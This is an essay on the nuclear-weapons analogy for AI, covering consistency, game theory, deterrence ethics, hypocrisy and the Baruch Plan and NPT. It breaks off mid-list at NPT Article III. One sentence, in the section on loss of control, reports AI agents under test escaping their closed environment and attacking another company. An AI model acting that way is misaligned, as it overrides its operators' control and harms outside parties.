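# The Nuclear Weapons Analogy and the Question of Opposing Others' AI While Building or Using One's Own

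## What is being compared, and what the comparison is meant to justify

Politicians, company executives and researchers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons, usually to convey how dangerous AI could become or to argue for a particular way of controlling it. Governments that pay for AI, companies that sell it and people who use it often oppose its development by others, which critics call inconsistent. A common reply also uses the nuclear comparison, arguing that nuclear-armed states have kept their own weapons while opposing other countries' weapons for decades. The United States, for example, keeps its own warheads and works to stop Iran from making one.

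In its plainest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that has nuclear weapons can oppose their spread to other states without contradicting itself.
2. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that make the first premise true.
3. So someone who builds or uses AI can oppose other people's AI without contradiction.

Either premise can fail, and for unrelated reasons. The first, a claim about ethics and strategy, fails if a state's reasons for stopping others apply just as well to its own arsenal. For example, a government that holds that nobody can be trusted with a bomb must include itself. The second, a claim about technology, fails if the nuclear case depends on features that AI lacks, such as a small number of owners or materials that inspectors can find. Someone who thinks the nuclear powers are hypocrites may still believe that AI is like the bomb, and conclude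 that nobody should build it.

The conclusion is also fairly modest. It clears the speaker of contradiction, and a perfectly consistent AI project can still be reckless.

### Who is speaking, and about which act

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, accepts the nuclear parallel and distinguishes two races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. Other writers don't separate the two. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies the prisoner's dilemma to both. Two players would each do better if both cooperated, but neither can trust the other, so each has reason to defect. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic keep racing for much the same reason as Washington and Beijing.

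States and AI companies may have similar incentives, but they are not in the same position. Rival states have no government above them to enforce an agreement, while rival companies in the same country share a government that could restrain them all at once. Daalder points out in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments go to war to keep Iran from getting the bomb and forbid private firms to own one, yet leave firms almost free to develop a technology that one of their chief executives likens to weaponizable nuclear material. A chief executive who cites the nuclear powers as a precedent is therefore claiming a right that those powers have never given to a business.

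Some people and organisations use AI but oppose its further development, such as a campaigner who uses a chatbot to draft letters against new data centres. This position has no obvious nuclear counterpart, because the public cannot buy access to nuclear weapons.

It matters just as much which act the speaker performs and which act they oppose. "Having AI" can mean any of four things:

- **Building** is making the thing: assembling a bomb, or training a new AI model.
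- **Holding** is keeping it under one's control.
- **Using** is detonating the bomb, or running the model.
- **Spreading** is giving others the thing or the means to make it. With AI this includes selling advanced chips and publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify.

A nuclear power benefits from its arsenal mostly by holding it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and an arsenal can serve its purpose for decades without being fired. An AI company that held a model and never ran it would earn nothing. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) observes that the business model of AI relies on rapid, widespread distribution and use. AI companies also keep building new models, because models lose their value faster than warheads do. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against those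 who do the same thing they oppose, as when a laboratory trains its next model and objects to a competitor training one. It is weaker against someone who only uses models that already exist.

### The nuclear terms

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to carry it out. When each of two powers could destroy the other even after being struck first, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes MAD as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. Deterrence gives a state a reason to hold weapons it hopes never to use, which is much of why the first premise is plausible.

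Non-proliferation means preventing a technology from spreading to actors that do not yet have it, whether or not those that have it give it up. It is unequal by design, and its main legal instrument, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. In practice, it relies mainly on control of enriched uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the arrangement as an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear materials to countries that want energy and withhold them from countries seeking weapons. Such a cartel works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

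In arms control, two or more states agree to limit their own weapons, usually with some means of checking compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their missiles. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, this method has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states could observe, and it probably would not carry over to advanced AI. Arms control differs from unilateral disarmament, in which a state gives up a weapon without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. It is closer to conditional restraint, a policy of stopping if and only if rivals can be shown to have stopped too. A government that offers arms control has less of a consistency problem than one that offers only non-proliferation, because it is offering to limit its own weapons.

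### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI when more capable ones surpass it, even if it has not changed. In the policy literature, the term also tends to mean models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

Much of the nuclear comparison is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans in almost every intellectual task, rather than present systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare its possible arrival to the invention of the nuclear bomb. AI Frontiers calls the concept ambiguous and unproven, but allows that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage like the one nuclear weapons gave. The second premise is therefore most plausible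 for a technology that nobody has yet, which makes it hard to test.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The wrong people can get hold of a bomb, or it can go off by accident, but it does not pursue a task. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and attacked another company. The possibility of losing control also raises doubts about applying nuclear deterrence theory to AI. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter essay, accepts that states can be deterred and terrorist groups much less so, but asks whether AI can be deterred at all, since deterrence requires the capacity to hurt.

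Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons is a separate question from whether AI should have any part in launching them. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, suspects that most people think first of the question about launching.

### How common the comparison is

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has looked for models among the bodies that oversee nuclear technology, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

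American officials have drawn on nuclear history for quite different ends. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, to race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, asked instead for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union.

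Altman's policy of inspection and Wright's policy of racing are close to opposites. Someone who accepts that AI is like the bomb still has to decide which part of nuclear history to repeat, and only some parts concern opposing a rival's programme.

### What researchers have made of it

The fullest survey of the academic literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then added works from their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly use nuclear history or theory. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging much with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular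 applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

Those rules suit a survey of lessons, but they probably bias the sample toward writers who find the analogy useful. A writer who thinks it worthless has little reason to study a nuclear case at length in order to give advice on AI. The 43 works can show how people who value the analogy use it, but they are a poor guide to how many experts reject it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology. It includes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, in which he takes Soviet espionage as a warning that even wartime secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind. Other authors in this area examine the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance.

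A second area is international security and strategy. It includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. It also includes a formal model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The third area covers international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the most common model in these works, though most of them stress that it would fit badly. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Works in this fourth area are rather optimistic, and they have almost no bearing on the consistency argument, since licensing a reactor doesn't involve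 one armed power telling another to stay unarmed.

These works list broad similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and harmful uses, matter to the balance of power and could do damage on a global scale. Klyman and Piliero add a more practical similarity, which is that both depend on finite physical inputs. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, and AI needs advanced chips to supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

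The differences are more specific. Several recur in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Raised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Physical materials that inspectors can trace | Software that is easy to copy, running on chips | Hatz; Minval |
| Builders | States | Mostly firms, which made 51 notable models in 2023 against two by governments | Klyman and Piliero |
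| Range of uses | Military, with fairly hard lines between bomb-making and civil power | General; one system might help to design a drug or a neurotoxin | Klyman and Piliero |
| Value of having it | All or nothing: even a crude bomb changes a state's standing | Rises gradually with performance | AI Frontiers |
| Pace | Slower, under early state control | Unusually fast, and ahead of regulators | Hatz; Minval |
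| Checking compliance | Tests and stockpiles that others can observe | Hard to verify | Hatz; Perry World House |
| Agreement on the danger | Followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable event so far | Hatz; Minval |

These differences weaken the argument in different ways. Other people's AI is harder to stop because software is easy to copy, but one can consistently oppose something one cannot prevent. AI's range of uses is a more serious problem. Giving up advanced AI demands much more of a state than giving up the bomb, because the state might also lose medicines and economic growth, whereas a state without the bomb can still have nuclear electricity. The predominance of private firms is also a problem because, as Daalder pointed out, the nuclear order never licensed companies to hold the weapon.

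Hatz's central finding is that the analogy is still useful despite such differences, because its uses don't require a close likeness. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition. It offers cautionary cases, in which a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once discussed the international control of atomic energy.

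She is persuasive about research, but her defence is not much help to someone accused of inconsistency. She says herself that transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI would require the two to be closely similar. Someone who argues from the example of the nuclear powers is transferring something very like a policy, namely permission to keep one's own while opposing everyone else's.

The 2026 critics challenge both premises. The essay in Minval argues that admirers of the nuclear order overrate its record. President Kennedy forecast in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade. Nine have it today, but the essay attributes much of the difference to superpower pressure and the cost of the programmes. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to pressure from Washington, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea went ahead anyway. If that is right, the nuclear precedent is weaker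 than it looks, even before it is applied to AI.

War on the Rocks compares the people who make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters elect presidents and Congress can impeach them, whereas the executives answer to investors. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) goes further on the domestic side, arguing that for both AI and nuclear weapons, domestic governance is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

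## When opposing a rival's weapon is consistent with holding one's own

Critics who call the nuclear powers inconsistent usually mean one of three things. Some mean that the powers' aims contradict each other. Others mean that the powers are hypocritical, because they set a standard for everyone and exempt themselves from it without good reason. Others mean that the rule is unfair, because it favours the states that made it.

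Hypocrisy, unfairness and self-contradiction are different charges, and one can be true when another is not. A government that signs a ban on all nuclear weapons and secretly keeps a few is a hypocrite, even though the ban is fair. If a government says openly that it wants to be the only one with the bomb so that it can get its way, its demand is unfair, but it is neither hypocritical nor self-contradictory.

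Contradiction is the easiest charge to answer. The United States has kept its own nuclear weapons while opposing an Iranian bomb for decades, which shows that a state can pursue both aims. American officials contradict themselves only if their reason for opposing an Iranian bomb would also rule out American weapons. Charges of hypocrisy and unfairness are harder to settle because they depend on why a state holds its weapons and what it would give up, which outsiders can't easily see.

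### Two rivals and three kinds of holder

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. A scores each of the four possible outcomes, giving higher scores to those it prefers. The table gives invented scores for three kinds of state A might be.

| State A | Both refrain | A alone builds | Both build | B alone builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant holder | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
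| Opportunist | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Monopolist | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The reluctant holder would most like neither state to have the bomb. The opportunist would most like to be the only one armed, but would be fairly content if neither state had the bomb. The monopolist also wants most to be the only one armed, but would rather both states had the bomb than neither.

All three want B to refrain, whatever A does. If A builds, B's restraint raises A's score from 1 to 3 for the reluctant holder, from 1 to 4 for the opportunist and from 2 to 4 for the monopolist. If A refrains, B's restraint raises it from 0 to 4, 3 and 1 respectively. A's opposition to B's bomb is therefore no evidence of A's motives, since a government that wants disarmament would impose the same sanctions on B as one that wants to dominate its neighbours.

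The fact that A has weapons is not much better evidence. If B builds, all three types build too, because each would rather match B than be the only one unarmed. Their choices differ only if B refrains, in which case the reluctant holder also refrains, since it prefers 4 to 3, while the opportunist and the monopolist build.

When both states are reluctant holders, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. In Kluth's version, two hunters can kill a stag together and eat for a long time, but if one defects, he gets only a rabbit and the other gets nothing. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by building, but a mutual build-up is also stable because neither dares to stop alone.

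Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, then refraining is worth 4*p* to A on average and building is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Refraining is better only when *p* is more than one half. This calculation treats the scores as amounts, while the rest of the example needs only their order. A reluctant holder that gives B a 40% chance of refraining will build, and it can still sincerely wish that neither state had the bomb.

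Two opportunists are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by refraining. Two monopolists are in what game theorists call deadlock, because both build and both prefer that to mutual restraint.

Kluth suggests that the United States and China could start playing a stag hunt over AI instead of a prisoner's dilemma. That is as hard to do with AI as with nuclear weapons, because two governments can't simply choose which game they are in. The opportunist differs from the reluctant holder only in preferring sole ownership to a world with no owners, so changing the game would require an opportunist to stop wanting the monopoly or face a penalty large enough to make it unattractive. Kluth also points out that rivals who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can reach stability, as he thinks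 happened in the Cold War through deterrence.

Suppose someone offers A and B a ban that binds both, with inspections good enough to catch cheating. The reluctant holder accepts because its favourite outcome is that neither side has the weapon, but the monopolist refuses, even if the alternative is an arms race, because it would rather both sides have the weapon than neither.

Whether the opportunist signs the ban depends on what would happen without it. If B is going to build anyway, the opportunist signs, because it gets 3 with the ban and 1 without it. If the opportunist expects to stay the only state with the bomb, it refuses, because it prefers the 4 from a monopoly to the 3 from a ban. Such a state would probably take up arms control at about the time its rival catches up. It also needs monitoring after it signs, since it would cheat if it could do so safely.

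A state with the monopolist's preferences isn't necessarily aggressive. India's conventional army is much larger than Pakistan's, so a ban that removed both countries' nuclear weapons would leave Pakistan worse off than it is today. Pakistan might refuse the ban for defensive reasons, and might accept it if the agreement also limited tanks and troops.

The example also assumes that a state controls the weapon it builds, which is reasonable for bombs but much less so for AI.

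### Whether a state may threaten what it must never do

A policy can be consistent and still be monstrous, so consistency doesn't settle whether A may build the weapon. Nuclear deterrence has usually involved a threat to kill enormous numbers of civilians.

The best-known moral objection, which McMahan calls the "Deontologist's Argument" in *Deterrence and Deontology*, concerns the intention behind that threat. According to this argument, deterrence requires a state to intend to use nuclear weapons immorally if attacked. That intention is itself wrong, so deterrence is wrong even if it works and nobody ever fires a missile. McMahan rejects the argument, though he believes there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

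The argument depends on what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978): "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." It seems to hold for conditional intentions too. If I resolve to kill my neighbour if he insults me again, and he doesn't, I am about as bad as if he had insulted me and I had killed him. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence, but Kavka set it out to show that it fails in that case.

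He imagined a superpower, N, that can see only one reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack by its rival, which is to threaten retaliation. N expects the threat to work if it is sincere, and fears that spies would expose a bluff. But N also knows that if the attack came, retaliation would be indefensible. It would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might finish off the human race. Kavka called N's position a Special Deterrent Situation, and defined it by four conditions, all of which the defender must reasonably and correctly believe to hold:

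1. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people, if attacked, in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The harm threatened is very large, and roughly equal to the harm prevented or smaller.
4. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka answered that N may form the intention, although acting on it would be wrong. An intention normally matters because it leads to an act. A deterrent intention also has what he called autonomous effects, since it influences the adversary, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. He also assumed that when a catastrophe is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences. He restricted this premise to cases where inaction would probably expose people to serious injustice and the risk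 of ending up doing something inherently evil is small.

Kavka acknowledged that his view has strange results. A rational and morally good leader can't form the intention to retaliate, even when the situation calls for it, because she can see that she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. She would first have to corrupt herself, or hand the decision to someone vengeful or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Kavka also concluded that if a government is already corrupt enough to mean its threat, reforming could be wrong. He thought the parties to the Cold War might be examples.

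Philosophers disagreed about the paradox. David Gauthier held that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka but warned that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. Kavka himself expected the paradox to arise rarely in practice, because a bluff is usually enough. His reasons for letting N make the threat also no longer hold if there is a substantial chance that N will launch.

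Kavka's argument may justify holding nuclear weapons, but it gives no reason to oppose other countries holding them, which is a further difficulty for anyone who uses it to defend the nuclear powers against a charge of hypocrisy. N could be any country, so an Iranian strategist who believed that only a bomb could prevent a nuclear attack on Iran could make the same argument.

### Nye's conditional defence, and the case against possession

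The political scientist Joseph Nye ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, where he had to defend both keeping American nuclear weapons and opposing their spread to other countries. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he recalls wondering at the time whether he was morally justified. He wrote his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) largely to try to answer that question for himself.

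Nye concluded that nuclear deterrence is acceptable only on conditions, which he summarised in five maxims:

1. Self-defence is a just but limited cause, which excludes ideological crusades.
2. A state must never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. It must minimise harm to innocent people.
4. It must reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
5. It must try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

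The third maxim has proved hard to apply. In *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*, a 1986 article in The Christian Science Monitor, Nye proposed that the United States stop aiming its missiles at Soviet cities, and saw little reason to think this would seriously weaken deterrence. By 2023 he expected less from such changes, because some military targets are close to cities. He thought innocent people's safety depended more on avoiding nuclear war than on the choice of targets.

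Nye's defence depends mostly on the last two maxims. He uses a calculation from the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total chance for all time is about 5%. Nye believes people can live moral lives with that risk. But if the chance stays at 1% a year, the total reaches about 63% within a century. A state with nuclear weapons can therefore use his defence only if it keeps making nuclear war less likely. The record he cites is mixed. The number of warheads worldwide fell from a Cold War peak of some 50,000 to about 13,000, but the countries that own them continue to modernise them.

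Like the reluctant holder, he opposes disarming alone because a rival might stay armed. In 1986 he argued that steps that seriously weaken deterrence only shift the risk from one group of innocent people to another. In his 2023 essay he added that such steps could embolden aggressors.

Ukraine's experience seems to support his view. It gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for security guarantees, and Russia invaded anyway. Nye himself is wary of the example because the weapons weren't ready for Ukraine to use, and trying to convert them would have taken time and might have prompted Russia to invade sooner.

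That last point is also part of his case against letting more states have nuclear weapons. A country close to getting the bomb passes through what he calls a "valley of vulnerability", in which it may be less secure than before. Regions also differ in how often they have civil wars and coups, and in how firmly civilians control the military. The chance of an accident grows with the number of nuclear states, and a crisis involving many of them is harder to manage.

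The political scientist Kenneth Waltz started from similar premises but reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nuclear weapons made the great powers prudent, they should do the same for regional rivals. This is a serious challenge to anyone who, like Nye, credits nuclear deterrence with contributing to the longest period without a great-power war in four centuries. Nye replies that regions differ, and that nuclear weapons are more likely to be used in some than in others, even if only by mistake.

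Nye's reply is plausible, but it probably gives nuclear powers less support than they would like. If each additional nuclear state makes an accident more likely, so does each of the nine that already exist. Existing holders differ from newcomers mainly in the danger of the transition, since disarming alone and arming for the first time can both invite attack. That is a good reason to stop at nine for now, but it doesn't entitle those nine to keep their weapons forever. A nuclear state that had a coup would also fail Nye's test of stability as badly as any newcomer.

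The Catholic Church used to hold a conditional view much like Nye's. According to Arocho Esteves's *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons threat, pope says*, popes and other Catholic leaders had long taught that deterrence could be acceptable as long as countries were really working towards a complete ban. In November 1985 the American Catholic bishops already saw increasing evidence that this condition was not being met, and soon afterwards the bishops of the United Methodist Church rejected deterrence outright.

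Francis abandoned the conditional position in November 2017. In his *Address to Participants in the International Symposium* (2017) on nuclear disarmament, he condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". Davenport (2017) reported in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons* that no pope had condemned possession before. Francis cited the catastrophic effects of any use and the risk of accidental detonation. He also thought the weapons give a false sense of security and serve a mentality of fear that affects everyone, including people far from any conflict.

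The argument from accidents is harder to answer than Kenny's because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Nye notes that a state may deter its enemies simply because it has the bomb and war is unpredictable, without any deliberate threat. Such a state need not have the wicked intention that Kenny objected to, but its warheads can still explode by mistake. Since everyone's warheads carry this risk, a nuclear power can't cite it against a rival and ignore it at home. The Holy See can consistently condemn both Iranian and American weapons.

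Francis gave governments less guidance, because he did not say whether one state should disarm while its rivals keep their weapons. He quoted John XXIII's statement that disarmament must be thorough and complete. Nye also calls abolition a worthy long-term goal, but holds that the greatest evil is the use of nuclear weapons, not their existence. The disagreement is partly about facts. Nye's conclusion follows if unilateral disarmament would make a nuclear attack more likely, while Francis has the better case if accidents are the larger danger. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

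### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

A nuclear power that fails Nye's conditions can still condemn a rival's programme. Philosophers have asked what is wrong when it does, and they distinguish whether a condemnation is correct from whether the speaker has the standing, or moral right, to make it.

G. A. Cohen raised the question about states in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), responding to an Israeli ambassador who had said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen thought Israel was in no position to condemn Palestinian terrorism, which is different from saying that the terrorism was justified. He argued that a critic can lose standing either by having done something similar or by sharing responsibility for the very act it condemns.

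A nuclear power that condemns a rival's weapons can face two complaints. The first is that it has done something similar by building its own arsenal. The second applies if it threatened a neighbour until the neighbour sought a bomb, because it then helped to cause what it condemns. This second complaint would remain even if the state later gave up its own weapons.

Cohen's article on standing to condemn soon drew a reply, *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?*, which argued that Cohen's own condemnation was groundless and angry, and that he had no standing to make it. Such disputes can continue indefinitely without anyone returning to the act first condemned.

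*Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, by Fritz and Miller, gives the most careful account of why hypocrisy matters. In their main example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the law school entrance test. Jeff reproaches Kate, who asks what right he has to blame her. Fritz and Miller don't think Jeff's cheating alone makes him a hypocrite, because he might blame himself just as much. He is a hypocrite if he has broken a rule, is disposed to blame others but not himself for breaking it, and has no good reason for the difference.

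They argue that a hypocrite in this sense forfeits the right to blame. Everyone has that right because people are morally equal, and someone who makes an unjustified exception of himself rejects the equality on which his own right depends. R. Jay Wallace had earlier argued that hypocrisy is wrong because it denies this equality. He held that people who blame others owe it to them to accept the same scrutiny, and that a hypocrite protects himself from criticism while exposing everyone else to it.

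Some philosophers deny that rejecting moral equality is what makes a hypocrite lose standing, and *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) answers three sets of their objections. The account is also a theory about persons, so it is harder to apply to governments, whose attitudes may change at the next election.

Even so, a nuclear power could try two defences based on Fritz and Miller's definition. First, it could say that it has done nothing blameworthy because its circumstances justify its arsenal, as a reluctant holder that meets Nye's conditions can. Second, it could say that it has a good reason to treat itself differently, such as better protection against accidents or coups, though getting the weapons first isn't such a reason.

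A government might also admit that its arsenal is wrong and say that it is trying to do better. Fritz and Miller give the example of Nina, who lies from weakness of will and feels awful every time, and they don't consider her a hypocrite. Isserow and Klein likewise deny that a mismatch between words and conduct is enough for hypocrisy. But Fritz and Miller add that repeatedly breaking a rule is some reason to doubt a person's remorse. A government that has expressed regret about its arsenal for fifty years while paying for new missiles has to overcome that doubt.

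States without nuclear weapons can more easily oppose a rival's weapons consistently, even though some of them would surely build a bomb if they could. *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, a paper on people who blame others for things they would do themselves, argues that such blame doesn't compromise the speaker's standing. On this view, a state that would build a bomb but lacks the means has as much standing to condemn its rival as a state that rejects nuclear weapons on principle.

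A hypocrite may still be right, since whether Kate cheated doesn't depend on who points it out. Macalester Bell, who criticizes the whole idea of standing to blame, observes that people can learn from the morally corrupt as well as the morally pure. Fritz and Miller accept that hypocritical blame can do good, but reply that this doesn't affect whether the hypocrite has a right to blame.

Noam Chomsky takes a harder line in *Who are the global terrorists?*, arguing that people who won't apply their own principles to themselves "plainly cannot be taken seriously" about right and wrong. That seems too strong as a rule for judging whether a criticism is true, since it would excuse a rival's programme because of who complained. A weaker version is easier to accept. According to *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, a speaker's lack of standing gives listeners a reason to suspect that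 the blame is inaccurate or disproportionate. When a nuclear power warns that a rival is six months from a bomb, other governments are right to ask for evidence, but they would be foolish to ignore good evidence.

Having the standing to blame a rival is also different from having the right to stop it. A government can have its navy stop a shipment of centrifuges without accusing the buyer of immorality. It may say only that the centrifuges would put it in danger, and a charge of hypocrisy has little force against that claim.

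### What the speaker would accept if the rule bound everyone

All three types of holder oppose a rival's bomb, and all three build if the rival does, so an observer can't tell them apart by their speeches or arsenals. They differ in whether they would accept a ban that bound everyone, including themselves, and that inspectors could verify. The reluctant holder would accept it, the monopolist would refuse, and the opportunist would accept if it faced an arms race but refuse if it expected to stay ahead.

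Whether the United States, for example, is a monopolist depends on whether it would sign a ban on nuclear weapons if Russia, China and the other nuclear states signed too and nobody could cheat. In 2022, Nye counted 91 signatories to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and none of them had any. The nine nuclear states' failure to sign doesn't prove that they are all monopolists, because a state that signed and disarmed alone would risk the worst outcome in the table.

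Governments can be dishonest about wanting a ban. A state that has a monopoly on a weapon can safely propose a ban that it knows its rival will reject, or one under which the rival disarms first. The terms of an offer therefore matter more than the offer itself, especially when the state making it is ahead, because an opportunist in that position would rather have no ban.

Conduct is better evidence of reluctance, when it is available. If B has verifiably refrained and nothing binds A, A will refrain too only if it is a reluctant holder. The nine nuclear states have rarely faced that situation, since most of them have a rival with the bomb. They can therefore keep calling themselves reluctant with little risk of being proved wrong.

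A state can oppose its rival's weapons without contradiction whether or not it would accept the ban. If it would accept the ban and meets its own standard in the meantime, it isn't being hypocritical either. A state that would refuse the ban may have a decent reason, as Pakistan might, but it is asking for an advantage over its rival and can't honestly claim that its only objection is to the weapon.

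## Nuclear treaties and the AI agreements modelled on them

A treaty specifies what each party gives up, so nuclear-armed states have had to put in writing how far they would follow the rule they want for others. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have taken nuclear weapons from every state, including the United States, in stages. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep them and obliges those five only to negotiate about disarmament. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own arsenals. Proposals for AI agreements borrow from all three and differ in much the same way on what the leader must give up.

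### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment). Los Alamos National Laboratory describes his plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy.

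Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Most of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which an American government committee had written earlier that year. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council should be able to veto them.

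The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the goal. Other countries would first accept inspectors and international control of their uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system and its punishments were in place and working. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of this exchange a "pinky promise".

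Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. He proposed that states ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and he left inspection for later. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. If the United States had stalled after both sides accepted Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have faced a nuclear-armed rival with its own programme shut down, the outcome that even a reluctant holder ranks last. If the United States had accepted Gromyko's order, it would have destroyed its bombs with no way to find the secret programme that the Soviet Union was already running.

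The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. The plan would have let foreign inspectors into a closed country and removed the Soviet veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit.

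It isn't clear that either government meant what it offered. Zaidi and Dafoe study the debates of 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). According to Hatz, they see the immediate post-war period as a rare time when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly. But they warn that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Carl Robichaud cites this in *Asterisk* to argue that neither leader saw the bomb mainly as a common threat.

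The negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the IAEA, which began work in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed. The ban in the plan's final stage would have bound everyone. The plan's weakness was that the United States would have received most of what it wanted before giving up anything.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

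By the mid-1960s five states had tested the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from following. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. The only justification for the cutoff is that these states already had the bomb. A state that first tested in 1968 would not have qualified, however well it guarded its warheads.

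Five articles contain most of the bargain:

- **Article I:** the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them.
- **Article II:** the other members may not acquire or make nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** those other members must accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material.
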